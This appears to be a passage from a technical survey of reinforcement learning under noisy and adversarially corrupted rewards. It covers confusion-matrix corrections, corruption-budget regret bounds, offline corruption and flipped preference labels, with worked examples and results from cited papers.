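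With three or more reward values, even uniform error rates can change the best policy, because the average observed reward need not be a linear function of the true reward. The sweeping robot earns 1 for a fast sweep, 0.4 for a slow one and 0 for recharging. Suppose the teacher reports half of the fast sweeps as 0 and everything else correctly. With γ = 0.9 and a flat battery at the start, the observed value of alternating between recharging and fast sweeps falls from 4.74 to 2.37. Always sweeping is still worth 4, so the robot stops recharging.

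### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, the learner can solve the equation above for the true reward and use the result in place of each report:

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ₊) / J

For the teacher with ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3, an observed 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and an observed 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.6 = −0.17. Neither is a possible true reward, but the averages are right:

- after a success, 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1
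- after a failure, 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0

On average, finishing is now worth 1 and lingering is worth 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the same formula to train language models.

Subtracting ρ₊ removes the incentive to linger, whereas dividing by J scales every reward equally and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An accurate ρ₊ therefore matters more than an accurate ρ₋. If the designer estimates ρ₊ as 0.05 when it is really 0.1, lingering still earns 0.05 per step before rescaling, or 1.0 in total, compared with 0.65 for finishing. If the designer estimates it as 0.2, each step without success earns −0.1 on average, and the learner may give up on tasks that take a long time.

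For M reward values, Wang and colleagues choose the corrected rewards so that the average in each row of the matrix equals the true reward. This gives M equations in M unknowns, with the solution

R̂ = C⁻¹ R

where R lists the possible rewards and C is the confusion matrix. In the sweeping example, an observed 1 becomes 2, while 0 and 0.4 stay as they are. The solution exists only if C is invertible. It isn't if, for instance, the teacher reports two different true rewards with the same probabilities, because no calculation can then tell them apart.

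When the rates vary between states, the learner can keep a separate matrix for each state. Using the right rates for the hall and the cellar restores their averages to 0.6 and 0.8. Using the average rates for both would not help, because applying the same shift and scaling to both can't restore their original order.

### What the noise costs

The two corrected rewards are 1/J apart, while the raw reports are 1 apart, so the correction multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by 1/J. The number of samples needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it is multiplied by 1/J², which is 2.8 for J = 0.6, 25 for J = 0.2 and 100 for J = 0.1. A learner that skips the correction needs the same increase in samples, because its noise stays the same size while the differences it has to detect are multiplied by J.

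Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges with probability 1 to the correct values, under the usual conditions on the learning rate. The corrected reward is bounded and its mean equals the true reward, so the standard proof applies.

Their other main theorem bounds the number of samples for a variant called phased Q-learning. This learner has a simulator that it can query about any action in any state, and it updates its estimates in T phases. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy within ε of the best value in every state after a number of queries of the order of

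S·A·T / (ε² (1 − γ)² det(C)²) × log(S·A·T / δ)

For two reward values, det(C) is J, so the noise multiplies the bound by 1/J². (When γ is close to 1, the inequalities in the proof call for up to another factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which the stated bound leaves out.)

Noise multiplies the number of samples needed by at most this factor. It makes the rewards harder to estimate but not the transitions, and the proof requires only enough samples to estimate whichever is harder. With γ = 0.95 and two reward values, the transitions remain harder to estimate until J drops below 0.1.

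Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the corrected reward with the raw one to reduce the variance, but this brings back part of the bias. In the lingering example, an equal mixture gives lingering a value of 1.0 and finishing 0.85, so the robot goes back to lingering.

### Estimating the error rates

The theorems assume that the learner knows the matrix. When it doesn't, Wang and colleagues have it estimate the matrix from the rewards the teacher reports. For each action in each state, the learner stores these rewards and takes the most common one as the true reward. It then pools all the actions with the same presumed true reward and counts how often the teacher's reports differ from it.

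Suppose the learner has 20 reports on each of two actions. For the first, fourteen reports are 1 and six are 0, so the true reward is presumably 1, and the estimate of ρ₋ is 6/20 = 0.3. For the second, two are 1 and eighteen are 0, so the estimate of ρ₊ is 2/20 = 0.1. In practice, the estimates pool reports from many more actions. If the learner keeps only recent reports, it can also track changing rates, as Wang and colleagues showed in a small MDP whose error rates changed three times during training.

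The estimate depends on several conditions:

- The true reward for each action has to be fixed. An action that succeeds 70% of the time under a perfect teacher produces the same reports as one that always succeeds under a teacher who rejects 30% of successes.
- The learner needs enough repeats. With three reports per action and a true error rate of 30%, the reports differ from the majority only 21% of the time on average, because the majority is sometimes wrong itself.
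- Most reports on each action have to be correct. If the teacher flips 70% of two-valued rewards, the vote gets every true reward backwards and puts the error rate at 30%. The correction then teaches the learner the opposite of the task.
- The teacher's errors have to vary. A sensor that always reads 1 in the shower never contradicts itself, so the learner concludes that it is accurate.

This last condition is why the result doesn't conflict with Everitt and colleagues' No Free Lunch theorem. As Wang and colleagues point out, the theorem allows any corruption, whereas they assume random errors generated by a confusion matrix.

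### Tests on control tasks and Atari games

CartPole is a simulated task in which the learner moves a cart to balance a pole. The learner earns 1 for every step, up to 200, and the episode ends early if the pole tips too far. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1, then compared learning from the uncorrected rewards with learning from rewards corrected using known or estimated flip rates. The table gives average scores for Q-learning and for DQN, which uses a neural network instead of a lookup table of values.

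| Flipped rewards | Learner | Uncorrected | Known rates | Estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Q-learning | 170 | 166 | 182 |
| 10% | DQN | 187 | 200 | 200 |
| 30% | Q-learning | 135 | 149 | 161 |
| 30% | DQN | 173 | 175 | 187 |
| 70% | Q-learning | 57 | 178 | 172 |
| 70% | DQN | 17 | 186 | 189 |

The uncorrected scores fit the argument about episode length. With 30% of rewards flipped, the average reward per step is still positive (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4), so keeping the pole up remains the best policy, and DQN's score drops only slightly. With 70% flipped, the average is −0.4, so a learner trained on the uncorrected rewards should learn to let the pole fall as soon as possible.

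The estimated flip rates work surprisingly well even when 70% of rewards are flipped, where a majority vote should get the true reward wrong. Wang and colleagues don't explain how their method avoids this error. They also often get higher scores with estimated rates than with known ones. They suggest that adding noise and then removing the bias encourages exploration, but most scores come from only three training runs, so chance may account for some of the differences.

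The CartPole results also show that reducing the variance of the rewards does not make up for leaving them biased. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) had earlier introduced a method that smooths the rewards, and Wang and colleagues tested a simple version that averages them. With 70% of rewards flipped, DQN scored 16 with averaging alone, 189 with the correction alone and 196 with both.

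In Pendulum, where the learner swings up a pendulum and keeps it upright, rewards are continuous, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 17 levels. At a noise level of 70%, the DDPG algorithm scored −8.76 without correction and −1.09 with correction using the known rates (0 is the best possible). Using more levels would represent the rewards more precisely but require estimating a larger matrix.

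They also trained PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on Atari games. These are the scores at a noise level of 30%:

| Game | Uncorrected | Known rates | Estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 |

Using the known rates helped in every game, but using estimated rates did not help in Phoenix and made results worse in Seaquest. The paper's headline improvement of 80.8% for estimated rates at this noise level is based on total scores across the five games, and Carnival alone accounts for about 70% of the gain.

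The estimate is less reliable here because the learner rarely sees the same screen twice. Wang and colleagues therefore treated 32 neighbouring screens as one state. If only one of those screens earns a point, the majority vote gives a true reward of 0, and the point is counted as a false positive. This could explain some of the poor results, although Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

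A neural network can pool reports from similar states without treating them as identical. The reward critic framework, whose conference version appeared in 2025, divides the range of rewards into intervals and uses a network to predict how likely each interval is, given the state, action and next state. It takes the most likely interval as the true one and shifts the observed reward into it. Another version also infers the number of intervals and the reward range.

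In four simulated robot tasks with randomly shifted rewards, the basic version scored best or within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the strongest rival. Wang and colleagues' estimate couldn't be used in these tasks because there were too many states and actions. Their correction did worse than plain PPO in two of the four tasks, even with the true matrix. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework* suggests that this is because the correction uses only the observed reward, not the state or action, and because its results depend on how the designer rescales the corrected rewards. The network still works only if the true interval is the most common report, so with two reward values it fails when more than half the reports are wrong, as a majority vote does.

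A designer with some correct labels can measure the error rates directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 computer tasks and set aside a third of them, with correct labels, to measure how often their judge was wrong. The judge sees the instruction and the final screenshot. Its error rates differed between operating systems, so they measured each system separately. After training with corrected rewards, separate agents for each system completed 20.3% of tasks on a macOS benchmark (up from 8.4% before training), 44.2% on a Windows benchmark (up from 33.1%) and 43.2% on a Linux benchmark (up from 28.3%). Correcting the rewards added an average of 5.1 percentage points over training on the raw verdicts.

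The identity doesn't easily explain this gain. The judge gives one verdict per episode, so the agent can't collect repeated false approvals by lingering. Within one operating system, the correction also shifts and scales every verdict in the same way. It could still change which policy is best if rewards are discounted, because a quick failure that the judge wrongly approves may be worth more than a success that takes many steps. Otherwise the gain has to come from the training process, for example from larger updates.

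Errors can also occur before the reward is computed. A reward machine is a small program that tracks which events have happened, such as picking up coffee and then reaching the office, and gives a reward when the sequence is complete. One misread event can put the machine in the wrong state and affect later rewards, which breaks the assumption that errors are independent. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) tests PROB-IRM, a method that learns the reward machine from noisy event sensors. When sensor confidence was 0.9 or higher, PROB-IRM did about as well on three simulated office tasks as a learner given the correct machine, but it fell behind on the harder tasks at 0.8.

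## A limited amount of arbitrary corruption (from 2019)

The corrections for random flips work only if every error comes from the same fixed table of probabilities. Another group of models assumes no pattern in the errors and lets an adversary choose them freely within the corruption budget C.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this budget for bandit problems, where each round is a single choice. One of its examples is click fraud, in which bots repeatedly trigger a competitor's advert without clicking on it, so that the advert looks unpopular. Another is a case without malice, in which building work next door makes a restaurant temporarily less attractive and misleads a system that recommends restaurants.

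*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extended the model to MDPs. Most episodes follow one fixed MDP, but in C of them the adversary can replace the rewards and transition probabilities with any others. The learner doesn't know which episodes are corrupted or how many.

### Measuring the corruption

Counting corrupted episodes treats a small error like a large one. Suppose a teacher rates one kind of behaviour 0.01 too high in 100,000 episodes. The count is 100,000, but the errors add up to 1,000. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) therefore adds up the sizes of the errors, with one total for rewards (Cʳ) and another for transitions (Cᵖ). For each step of an episode, Cʳ includes the largest change to the reward in any state, whether or not the learner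 visits that state.

Results also depend on whether the learner knows C, and on whether the adversary must act before the learner chooses or can see the choice first. Unless stated otherwise, the adversary below acts first, T is the number of episodes (or rounds, in a bandit problem), and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. The bounds omit constants, logarithms and most factors that depend on the size of the MDP.

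### Why optimistic learners fail

An optimistic learner faces the earlier choice between action A, worth 0.6, and action B, worth 0.5, for T = 1,000,000 rounds. It picks the action with the highest upper limit, which is the action's average reward so far plus √(ln T / n) after n tries. If the adversary reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner tries A, A's upper limit falls to √(13.8 / 56) = 0.497 after 56 tries. B's upper limit almost certainly stays above 0.5, so the learner never tries A again. It loses 0.1 in nearly every round, or about 100,000 in total, and the adversary has used a budget of at most 56.

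A learner that tries all actions in turn and discards the ones that look worse has the same weakness. Lykouris and colleagues showed in 2018 that an adversary who corrupts roughly the first log T rounds can make it permanently discard the best action.

If the learner knows the total corruption C, it can add C/n to its margin of error for an average of n reports, because the corruption can't shift that average by more than C/n. Ruling out an action that is worse than the best one by Δ then takes about C/Δ extra tries. Each extra try loses Δ, so the corruption adds about C to the total loss for every bad action.

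### Recovering from lies in a bandit problem

When C is unknown, the learner can't calculate this margin, so Lykouris and colleagues run several learners, called layers, in parallel. Each layer learns from a random sample of the rounds, about half the size of the previous layer's sample. If C is 1,000, a layer that receives one round in 1,024 gets about one corrupted round on average, so a small extra margin protects it. This layer learns slowly, but when it rules out an action, the faster layers have to drop that action too. Until then, the faster layers may be picking a bad action. This delay grows with C, so C multiplies the regret bound.

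*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced the multiplication with an addition. Its algorithm, BARBAR, divides time into periods, each typically about four times as long as the last, and uses only data from the previous period to decide how often to try each action. It never permanently discards an action, so actions that looked bad still get a few tries.

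Suppose the adversary corrupts 100 rounds in a period of 10,000. BARBAR picks actions at random, so the adversary can't target the rounds in which it will try a particular action. Each action receives roughly its share of the corrupted rounds, which shifts its observed average by about 0.01. In the next period of 40,000 rounds, the learner loses on the order of 400 in reward from an error of this size, and after that it has fresh data. The total loss from corruption is therefore proportional to C, and at most of order KC for K actions. Gupta and colleagues also constructed a case in which BARBAR loses that much.

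### Recovering from lies in an MDP

Elimination is harder in an MDP because the learner has to reach a state before it can test the actions there. A learner that picks at random among the actions it hasn't ruled out would open the earlier 20-switch lock about once in a million attempts. Lykouris and colleagues proved that the regret of simple elimination can grow exponentially with episode length.

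Their algorithm combines elimination with optimism. Each layer plans optimistically, but only with actions that the slower layers haven't ruled out. To correct the faster layers, a slower layer needs data from the states they visit, so the algorithm can switch at random from a faster layer to a slower one partway through an episode. The regret bound is of order (1 + C)√T + C², or better if the best actions are clearly better than the others.

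Chen and colleagues apply BARBAR to whole policies, treating each policy as one action. The sweeping robot, with two states, two actions and ten steps, has about a million (2²⁰) policies, because a policy can choose a different action in each state at each step. Trying each one separately would take far too long, so the learner runs a small number of policies that together explore the MDP, records the transitions and rewards, and combines these records to simulate all the other policies. The number of episodes it needs then grows with the logarithm of the number of policies (about 14 here), but the computing time still grows with the number of policies.

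If the exploration takes much longer than expected, the adversary must have altered many transitions, and the learner starts the exploration again. These restarts account for the second term in the bound:

√T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ)

If the teacher's only errors are wrong rewards, Cᵖ is 0 and the bound reduces to √T + Cʳ. When the adversary also alters transitions, the bound grows with the square of the corruption.

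*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) removed the square without requiring the learner to know C. Its method runs copies of an algorithm that needs C as an input, each with a different guess, such as 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. A copy with a high guess is safer but learns more slowly, so the method runs it less often. If a copy with a low guess earns clearly less reward than one with a higher guess, its guess was too low, and the method drops the lowest guess and starts again with the rest.

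The first guess can be as high as √T, because the regret is of that order even without corruption. With a million episodes and a true C of 50,000, the method drops at most about six guesses before the lowest remaining guess is high enough. The final regret bound is √T + C.

The table compares these bounds for a million episodes when the adversary can alter both rewards and transitions. No learner can lose more than a million, so any bound above that is uninformative.

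| Learner | Bound | C = 10 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, 2019 | (1 + C)√T + C² | 11,100 | empty |
| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 1,100 | empty |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,010 | 2,000 |

These results apply to MDPs small enough to store in a table. In linear MDPs, where a weighted sum of d features describes each state and action, Wei and colleagues reach √T + C only with an algorithm that takes too long to run. Their practical algorithm has a bound of √((1 + C)T), about 32,000 for C = 1,000. A similar gap remains in newer work on contextual bandits, where the learner sees a description of the situation before each choice. The bound in *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) still multiplies C by T under the square root.

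### When only the rewards are wrong

Most of the difficulty so far comes from altered transitions. If the adversary alters only rewards, a learner can use an algorithm designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes. The oldest of these algorithms is EXP3, which is for bandit problems.

EXP3 picks actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated total rewards. It divides each reward by the probability of picking that action. If an action with a 1% chance of being picked gives a reward of 0.5, the reward counts as 50 when the learner picks the action and as 0 in all other rounds, which averages 0.5. The learner can come to favour an action that looked bad early on, because it keeps trying that action and the total keeps growing.

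Such an algorithm guarantees that, measured by the reported rewards, it loses at most some amount R compared with any fixed policy, with R of order √T. A short argument turns this into a guarantee about true rewards. Let V(π) be the true value of policy π, and Ṽₖ(π) its value in episode k according to the teacher. Suppose the teacher's errors change the value of any policy in that episode by at most cₖ, and these amounts add up to C. For the best policy π* and the learner's policy πₖ,

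- V(π*) ≤ Ṽₖ(π*) + cₖ
- V(πₖ) ≥ Ṽₖ(πₖ) − cₖ

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding up all episodes gives

true regret ≤ Σₖ [Ṽₖ(π*) − Ṽₖ(πₖ)] + 2C ≤ R + 2C

The learner doesn't need to know C, or even that the teacher makes mistakes. In the 2021 version of their paper on MDPs, Lykouris and colleagues acknowledge that a concurrent algorithm of this kind by Jin, Jin, Luo, Sra and Yu handles reward errors better than theirs unless C is small.

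The same approach doesn't extend to transitions. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a result that if the adversary can choose all transitions freely, the lowest possible regret against policies that can use the whole history is of order √((SA)ᴴT). For the sweeping robot's ten steps, (SA)ᴴ is about a million, so a million episodes aren't enough to guarantee anything. Models with altered transitions therefore need a limit on C, while R stays at √T however often the teacher changes the rewards.

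When one policy is clearly the best, a learner can improve on √T. Wei and colleagues proved a bound of min(1/Δ, √T) + C, where Δ is the lead of the best policy over the second best. After a million episodes, √T is 1,000, but if Δ = 0.1, the first term is only 10, ignoring constants and other factors.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound of order U + √(UC), plus smaller terms, for an algorithm that adjusts its policy directly. Here

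U = H²S⁴A log²(T) / Δ_min

and Δ_min is the smallest gap between a best action and a worse one. U grows much more slowly than √T, but it starts high. With S = 2, A = 2, H = 10 and a gap of 0.1, it is about 6 million after a million episodes. The sweeping robot could lose at most 5.4 million in that time, even if it never earned anything. The advantage therefore appears only in much longer runs. The √(UC) term also doesn't remove the usual cost of C. Wei and colleagues point out that an earlier bound of this form used a different definition of regret, and they list it with a full C when regret is measured in true rewards.

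### Why no learner can avoid the C term

Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, and the adversary reports 0 for both in the first C rounds. These reports contain no information about which action is better, so the learner can only guess. In one of the two possible cases, it loses at least C/2 on average, whatever algorithm it uses and even if it knows C.

Lykouris and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a learner's regret grows only logarithmically when all rewards are correct, it loses an amount proportional to C on some corrupted problems. This is true even if the learner knows that the corruption is either zero or one particular amount.

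The effect of the C term depends on its size relative to the number of episodes. The table shows the average loss per episode that the bound √T + 2C allows.

| Corruption | 1 million episodes | 100 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| C = 1,000 in total | 0.003 | 0.00012 |
| Full-sized errors in 5% of episodes | 0.101 | 0.1001 |

A total of 1,000 errors is practically harmless, and their effect fades as training continues. If errors occur in 5% of episodes, C grows in proportion to T, so longer training doesn't reduce the second part of the loss.

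A tighter bound would not remove this problem. Suppose action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 45%. In 5% of rounds, the adversary reports a failure of B as a success, so both actions appear to succeed half the time. The learner would see the same reports if the true success rates were swapped and the adversary inflated A's instead. In at least one of these cases, the learner loses an average of 0.025 or more successes per round, however long it trains.

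*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for Q-learning. Its algorithm tolerates false rewards and occasional extreme ones, and learns from a single continuous run without knowing how the true rewards vary. Its error bound matches that of ordinary Q-learning with correct rewards, except for an added term proportional to the fraction of rewards that are corrupted. The paper also proves that no algorithm can eliminate this extra error.

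Real teachers may do much less damage at the same error rate. If a teacher's verdicts on single choices are flipped at random 5% of the time, for example, the same action still looks best in the long run. The budget model allows a permanent loss because it also has to cover a teacher whose 5% of errors all favour the wrong action.

### An adversary who waits for the learner's choice

The argument for reward errors requires the teacher to fix the rewards for an episode before the learner chooses. If the adversary can wait until after the learner chooses, it can save its corruption budget for when a false reward does the most harm. EXP3 is especially vulnerable because when it picks an action that it chooses only 1% of the time, it multiplies any error in the reward by 100.

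A learner that doesn't know C faces a more basic problem. Suppose A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5, all reports are correct, and a learner has a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, which means it picked B at most 10,000 times. Now suppose B is really worth 0.7, but the adversary lowers the reported reward by 0.2 each time the learner picks B. The learner sees the same reports as before, so it again picks B at most 10,000 times, and its regret is about 99,000. The adversary has used a budget of only 2,000.

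An adversary who had to act first would need to lower B's reward in every round, which would take a budget of 200,000. With four times as many rounds, the waiting adversary would need twice the budget and could cause four times the loss. Regret can therefore grow with C², as does Chen and colleagues' bound for this adversary, √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)². Their learner discards policies permanently, but uses margins wide enough to keep the best one if total corruption is below about √(HT).

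A learner that knows C can avoid the squared term by trying each action enough times that the false rewards can't mislead it. The reward it loses still grows with the number of actions. If one of ten actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, an adversary with C = 1,000 can report 0 the first 1,000 times the learner picks the good one. The learner may have to try all ten actions about 1,000 times each. For MDPs in which the learner knows the number of corrupted episodes, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proved upper and lower bounds that both contain a term CSA.

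In linear problems, the number of features d replaces the number of actions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies the hardest combination, in which the true rewards change arbitrarily and the adversary sees the learner's choice before falsifying the report. The best earlier bound was √(d³T) + dC, and that work left open whether d√T + dC was possible. The 2026 paper reports a nearly optimal bound, whose corruption term matches the lower bound of order dC. For d = 100, replacing √(d³T) with d√T makes the first term ten times smaller.

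### Learning from a corrupted dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner can't try actions itself and has to learn from a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If a record is false, the learner can't check it by trying the action again.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary rewrite any fraction ε of the records. They proved that in a linear MDP with d features, the learner's policy can fall short of the best one by order dε, even if the adversary changes only rewards. A tabular MDP is a special case in which d is the number of state-action pairs.

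The proof in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a tree-shaped MDP in which the reward for one action at the end of one branch is hard to detect. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs with equally many records, and the adversary can rewrite 0.1% of all records, which is enough to rewrite a tenth of the records for any one pair. If one pair gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 5% and the others always give 0, the adversary can change every 1 in the dataset to 0. The learner then can't tell which pair gives the reward, and may miss an average reward of 0.05 at every step it could have spent there. A larger dataset doesn't help if the adversary can still rewrite 0.1% of it.

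If the total amount of corruption C is fixed instead, its effect shrinks as the dataset grows. For linear MDPs with n recorded episodes, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) achieves an extra error of order Cd/n, matching the lower bound. The paper gives Zhang and colleagues' earlier bound as d√(C/n). With d = 10, C = 100 and a million episodes, the extra error falls from 0.1 under the earlier bound to 0.001 under the new one. The two settings differ slightly, because Ye and colleagues' adversary acts during data collection, so one false transition can change the rest of an episode.

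Their method gives less weight to records that have few others like them. Suppose a learner fits a line y = wx through 100 records at x = 1 and one record at x = 10. A lie of size 1 about one of the 100 shifts w by 0.005, but the same lie about the isolated record shifts it by 0.05. The method scores each record by how poorly the rest of the data covers it, and the score is 0.07 for each of the 100 and 0.71 for the isolated one. If a record's score exceeds a threshold α, the method divides the record's weight by the ratio of the score to α. With α = 0.1, the isolated record gets about a seventh of its normal weight, and a lie about it shifts w by 0.012. Reweighting the records also changes their scores, so the method recalculates both until they stabilize.

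The method also gives less weight to isolated records that are uncorrupted, so the learner needs more data to learn about rare situations. The theorem requires the learner to know C and the records to cover what the best policy would do. In experiments with corrupted data, a practical version of the method improved on the previous best algorithm of its type by 104%.

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) applies such weights to a learner that builds a model of the transitions. The learner's regret is of order √T + C when it learns by trial and error, and corruption adds an error of order C/n when it learns from a fixed dataset. However, the learner knows the true rewards and the adversary alters only the transitions, so these guarantees don't cover a teacher who gives wrong scores.

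### A state that is always wrong

A budget also suits temporary reward errors much better than persistent ones. A teacher who misunderstands the task for the first 200 episodes and then scores correctly uses at most 200 of the budget. A faulty sensor in the shower, as in Everitt and colleagues' corrupt reward MDP, adds 1 to C in every episode if it makes a worthless visit look like a perfect episode. After a million episodes, C is a million, and the bound √T + 2C is more than the learner could lose.

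Chen et al. and Wei et al. count this error even in episodes when the robot never enters the shower, because they take the largest error in any state. Ye et al. count only errors in the states and actions that occur, but the false reward attracts the robot to the shower, and the count rises at every visit. If the robot spends 900,000 episodes in the shower, C is 900,000, and a bound of √T + C allows it to lose all the reward from those episodes. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* also points out that the best bounds for corrupted MDPs can still be linear in the number of episodes.

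Everitt and colleagues instead count the states that give wrong readings. One faulty shower among 1,000 rooms is a small amount of corruption by their measure, however often the robot goes there. Their model can't describe a teacher who lies once about each of the 1,000 rooms and is right every other time, because they assume a state always gives the same reading. In the budget model, that teacher has a C of at most 1,000, which does little harm over a million episodes.

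The budget bounds are still useful for a permanent error if it is small. If the teacher's scores are always within 0.01 of the truth for every policy, C is at most 0.01T and the learner loses at most about 0.02 per episode in the long run. Researchers call this case misspecification, and Wei and colleagues use a second measure of corruption to connect their results to it. None of this helps with the shower, where the error is as large as the reward, or with a person who gives full marks to the same bad behaviour every time.

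## Comparisons with flipped answers (from 2021)

A teacher who can't score behaviour consistently may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the learner shows the teacher pairs of short stretches of behaviour and fits a reward function to the teacher's choices. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to improve its policy on that reward, and repeats the process with new pairs. Developers train language models in a similar way, using pairs of responses to the same prompt.

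### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard model of such answers comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each attempt has a true reward, and the teacher prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = r*(A) − r*(B)

This is also a model of teacher error, in which the teacher often errs when the gap g is small but rarely when it is large. The errors are independent, but their rate depends on the pair.

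The error rate also shows how large the gap is. Suppose the sweeping robot can leave a floor spotless, clean or dirty. A careful route always leaves it clean, while an ambitious route leaves it spotless 72% of the time and dirty otherwise. Answers from a teacher who never errs would give only the order of the three results, which isn't enough to tell which route is better. If a Bradley–Terry teacher prefers spotless to clean 73% of the time and clean to dirty 95% of the time, those rates imply gaps of about 1 and 3. If a dirty floor counts as 0, the careful route is worth 3 and the ambitious one 0.72 × 4 = 2.88, so the careful route is better.

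Very clear comparisons reveal less because the teacher almost never errs on them. The last column below shows how many comparisons of one pair are needed to reduce the standard error of the estimated gap to 0.1.

| True gap | Chance of a wrong answer | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 430 |
| 1 | 27% | 510 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 15,000 |

Comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of the reward when the two stretches of behaviour have the same length. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so the teacher's answers stay the same. But this addition can still change the best policy when the learner's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts, as it did for the robot that lingered to collect false approvals.

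### Choosing which pairs to compare

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied a learner whose teacher makes only Bradley–Terry errors. The learner chooses among a fixed set of answers and is penalized, with weight β, for departing from its initial model.

An earlier algorithm, VPO, draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy. In one of Li and Yan's examples, one answer is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. If VPO doesn't draw the good answer at first, it may keep comparing the two bad ones, which doesn't resolve the uncertainty about how each compares with the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, VPO loses at least 0.5 per round for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by β.

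Comparing every new answer with one fixed answer can fail too. Suppose the fixed answer is worth 0 and two candidates are worth 10 and 8. Both beat the fixed answer more than 99.9% of the time, so the learner can hardly tell them apart. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 88% of the time.

Li and Yan's algorithm therefore compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, which improves as training continues. Without the penalty, the algorithm's regret over T rounds grows as √T, the same rate as with correct numerical rewards. With the penalty, it grows as T^((β + 1)/(β + 2)), and the exponent is only 0.505 for β = 0.02.

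### Simulated teachers with one fault each

Real teachers also make errors that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't predict. Most early experiments ignored these errors and used a simulated teacher that always preferred the stretch of behaviour with more true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) added five simulated teachers, each with a single fault.

| Teacher | Fault |
|---|---|
| Random | Errs as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts |
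| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the comparison |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the next one |
| Silent | Doesn't answer when both stretches are poor |
| Undecided | Calls two stretches equal when their rewards are close |

The experiments used two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms often performed poorly with the random and mistaken teachers, which were the most harmful. The random teacher's errors follow the same model that the algorithms use to fit the reward, so noise can hurt performance even when the algorithm has the right model of the teacher.

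The silent and undecided teachers did little harm, and on the four-legged robot they were more useful than the perfect teacher. Lee and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that a perfect teacher answers just as definitely when two options are close as when they are far apart, which may lead the learner to exaggerate small differences. Answering "equal" when the options are close prevents this.

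Lee and colleagues also varied how the learner selected pairs for the teacher to compare. On the four-legged robot, it learned best when it selected the pairs for which its predictions were least certain. This held even with the undecided teacher, which labeled more of those pairs as equal.

### Random flips

The mistaken teacher differs most from the Bradley–Terry model on clear comparisons. At a gap of 10, the model predicts one error in about 22,000 answers, while this teacher gets one in ten wrong.

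Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model such a teacher by flipping each Bradley–Terry answer with probability ε. The teacher then reports a preference for A with probability

(1 − ε) σ(g) + ε (1 − σ(g)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(g)

The factor 1 − 2ε is the discrimination index J. A learner that doesn't know about the flips treats them as evidence that the gaps are small. With ε = 0.1, it infers the following gaps:

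| True gap | Reported preference for the better attempt | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 86% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 89% | 2.14 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.20 |

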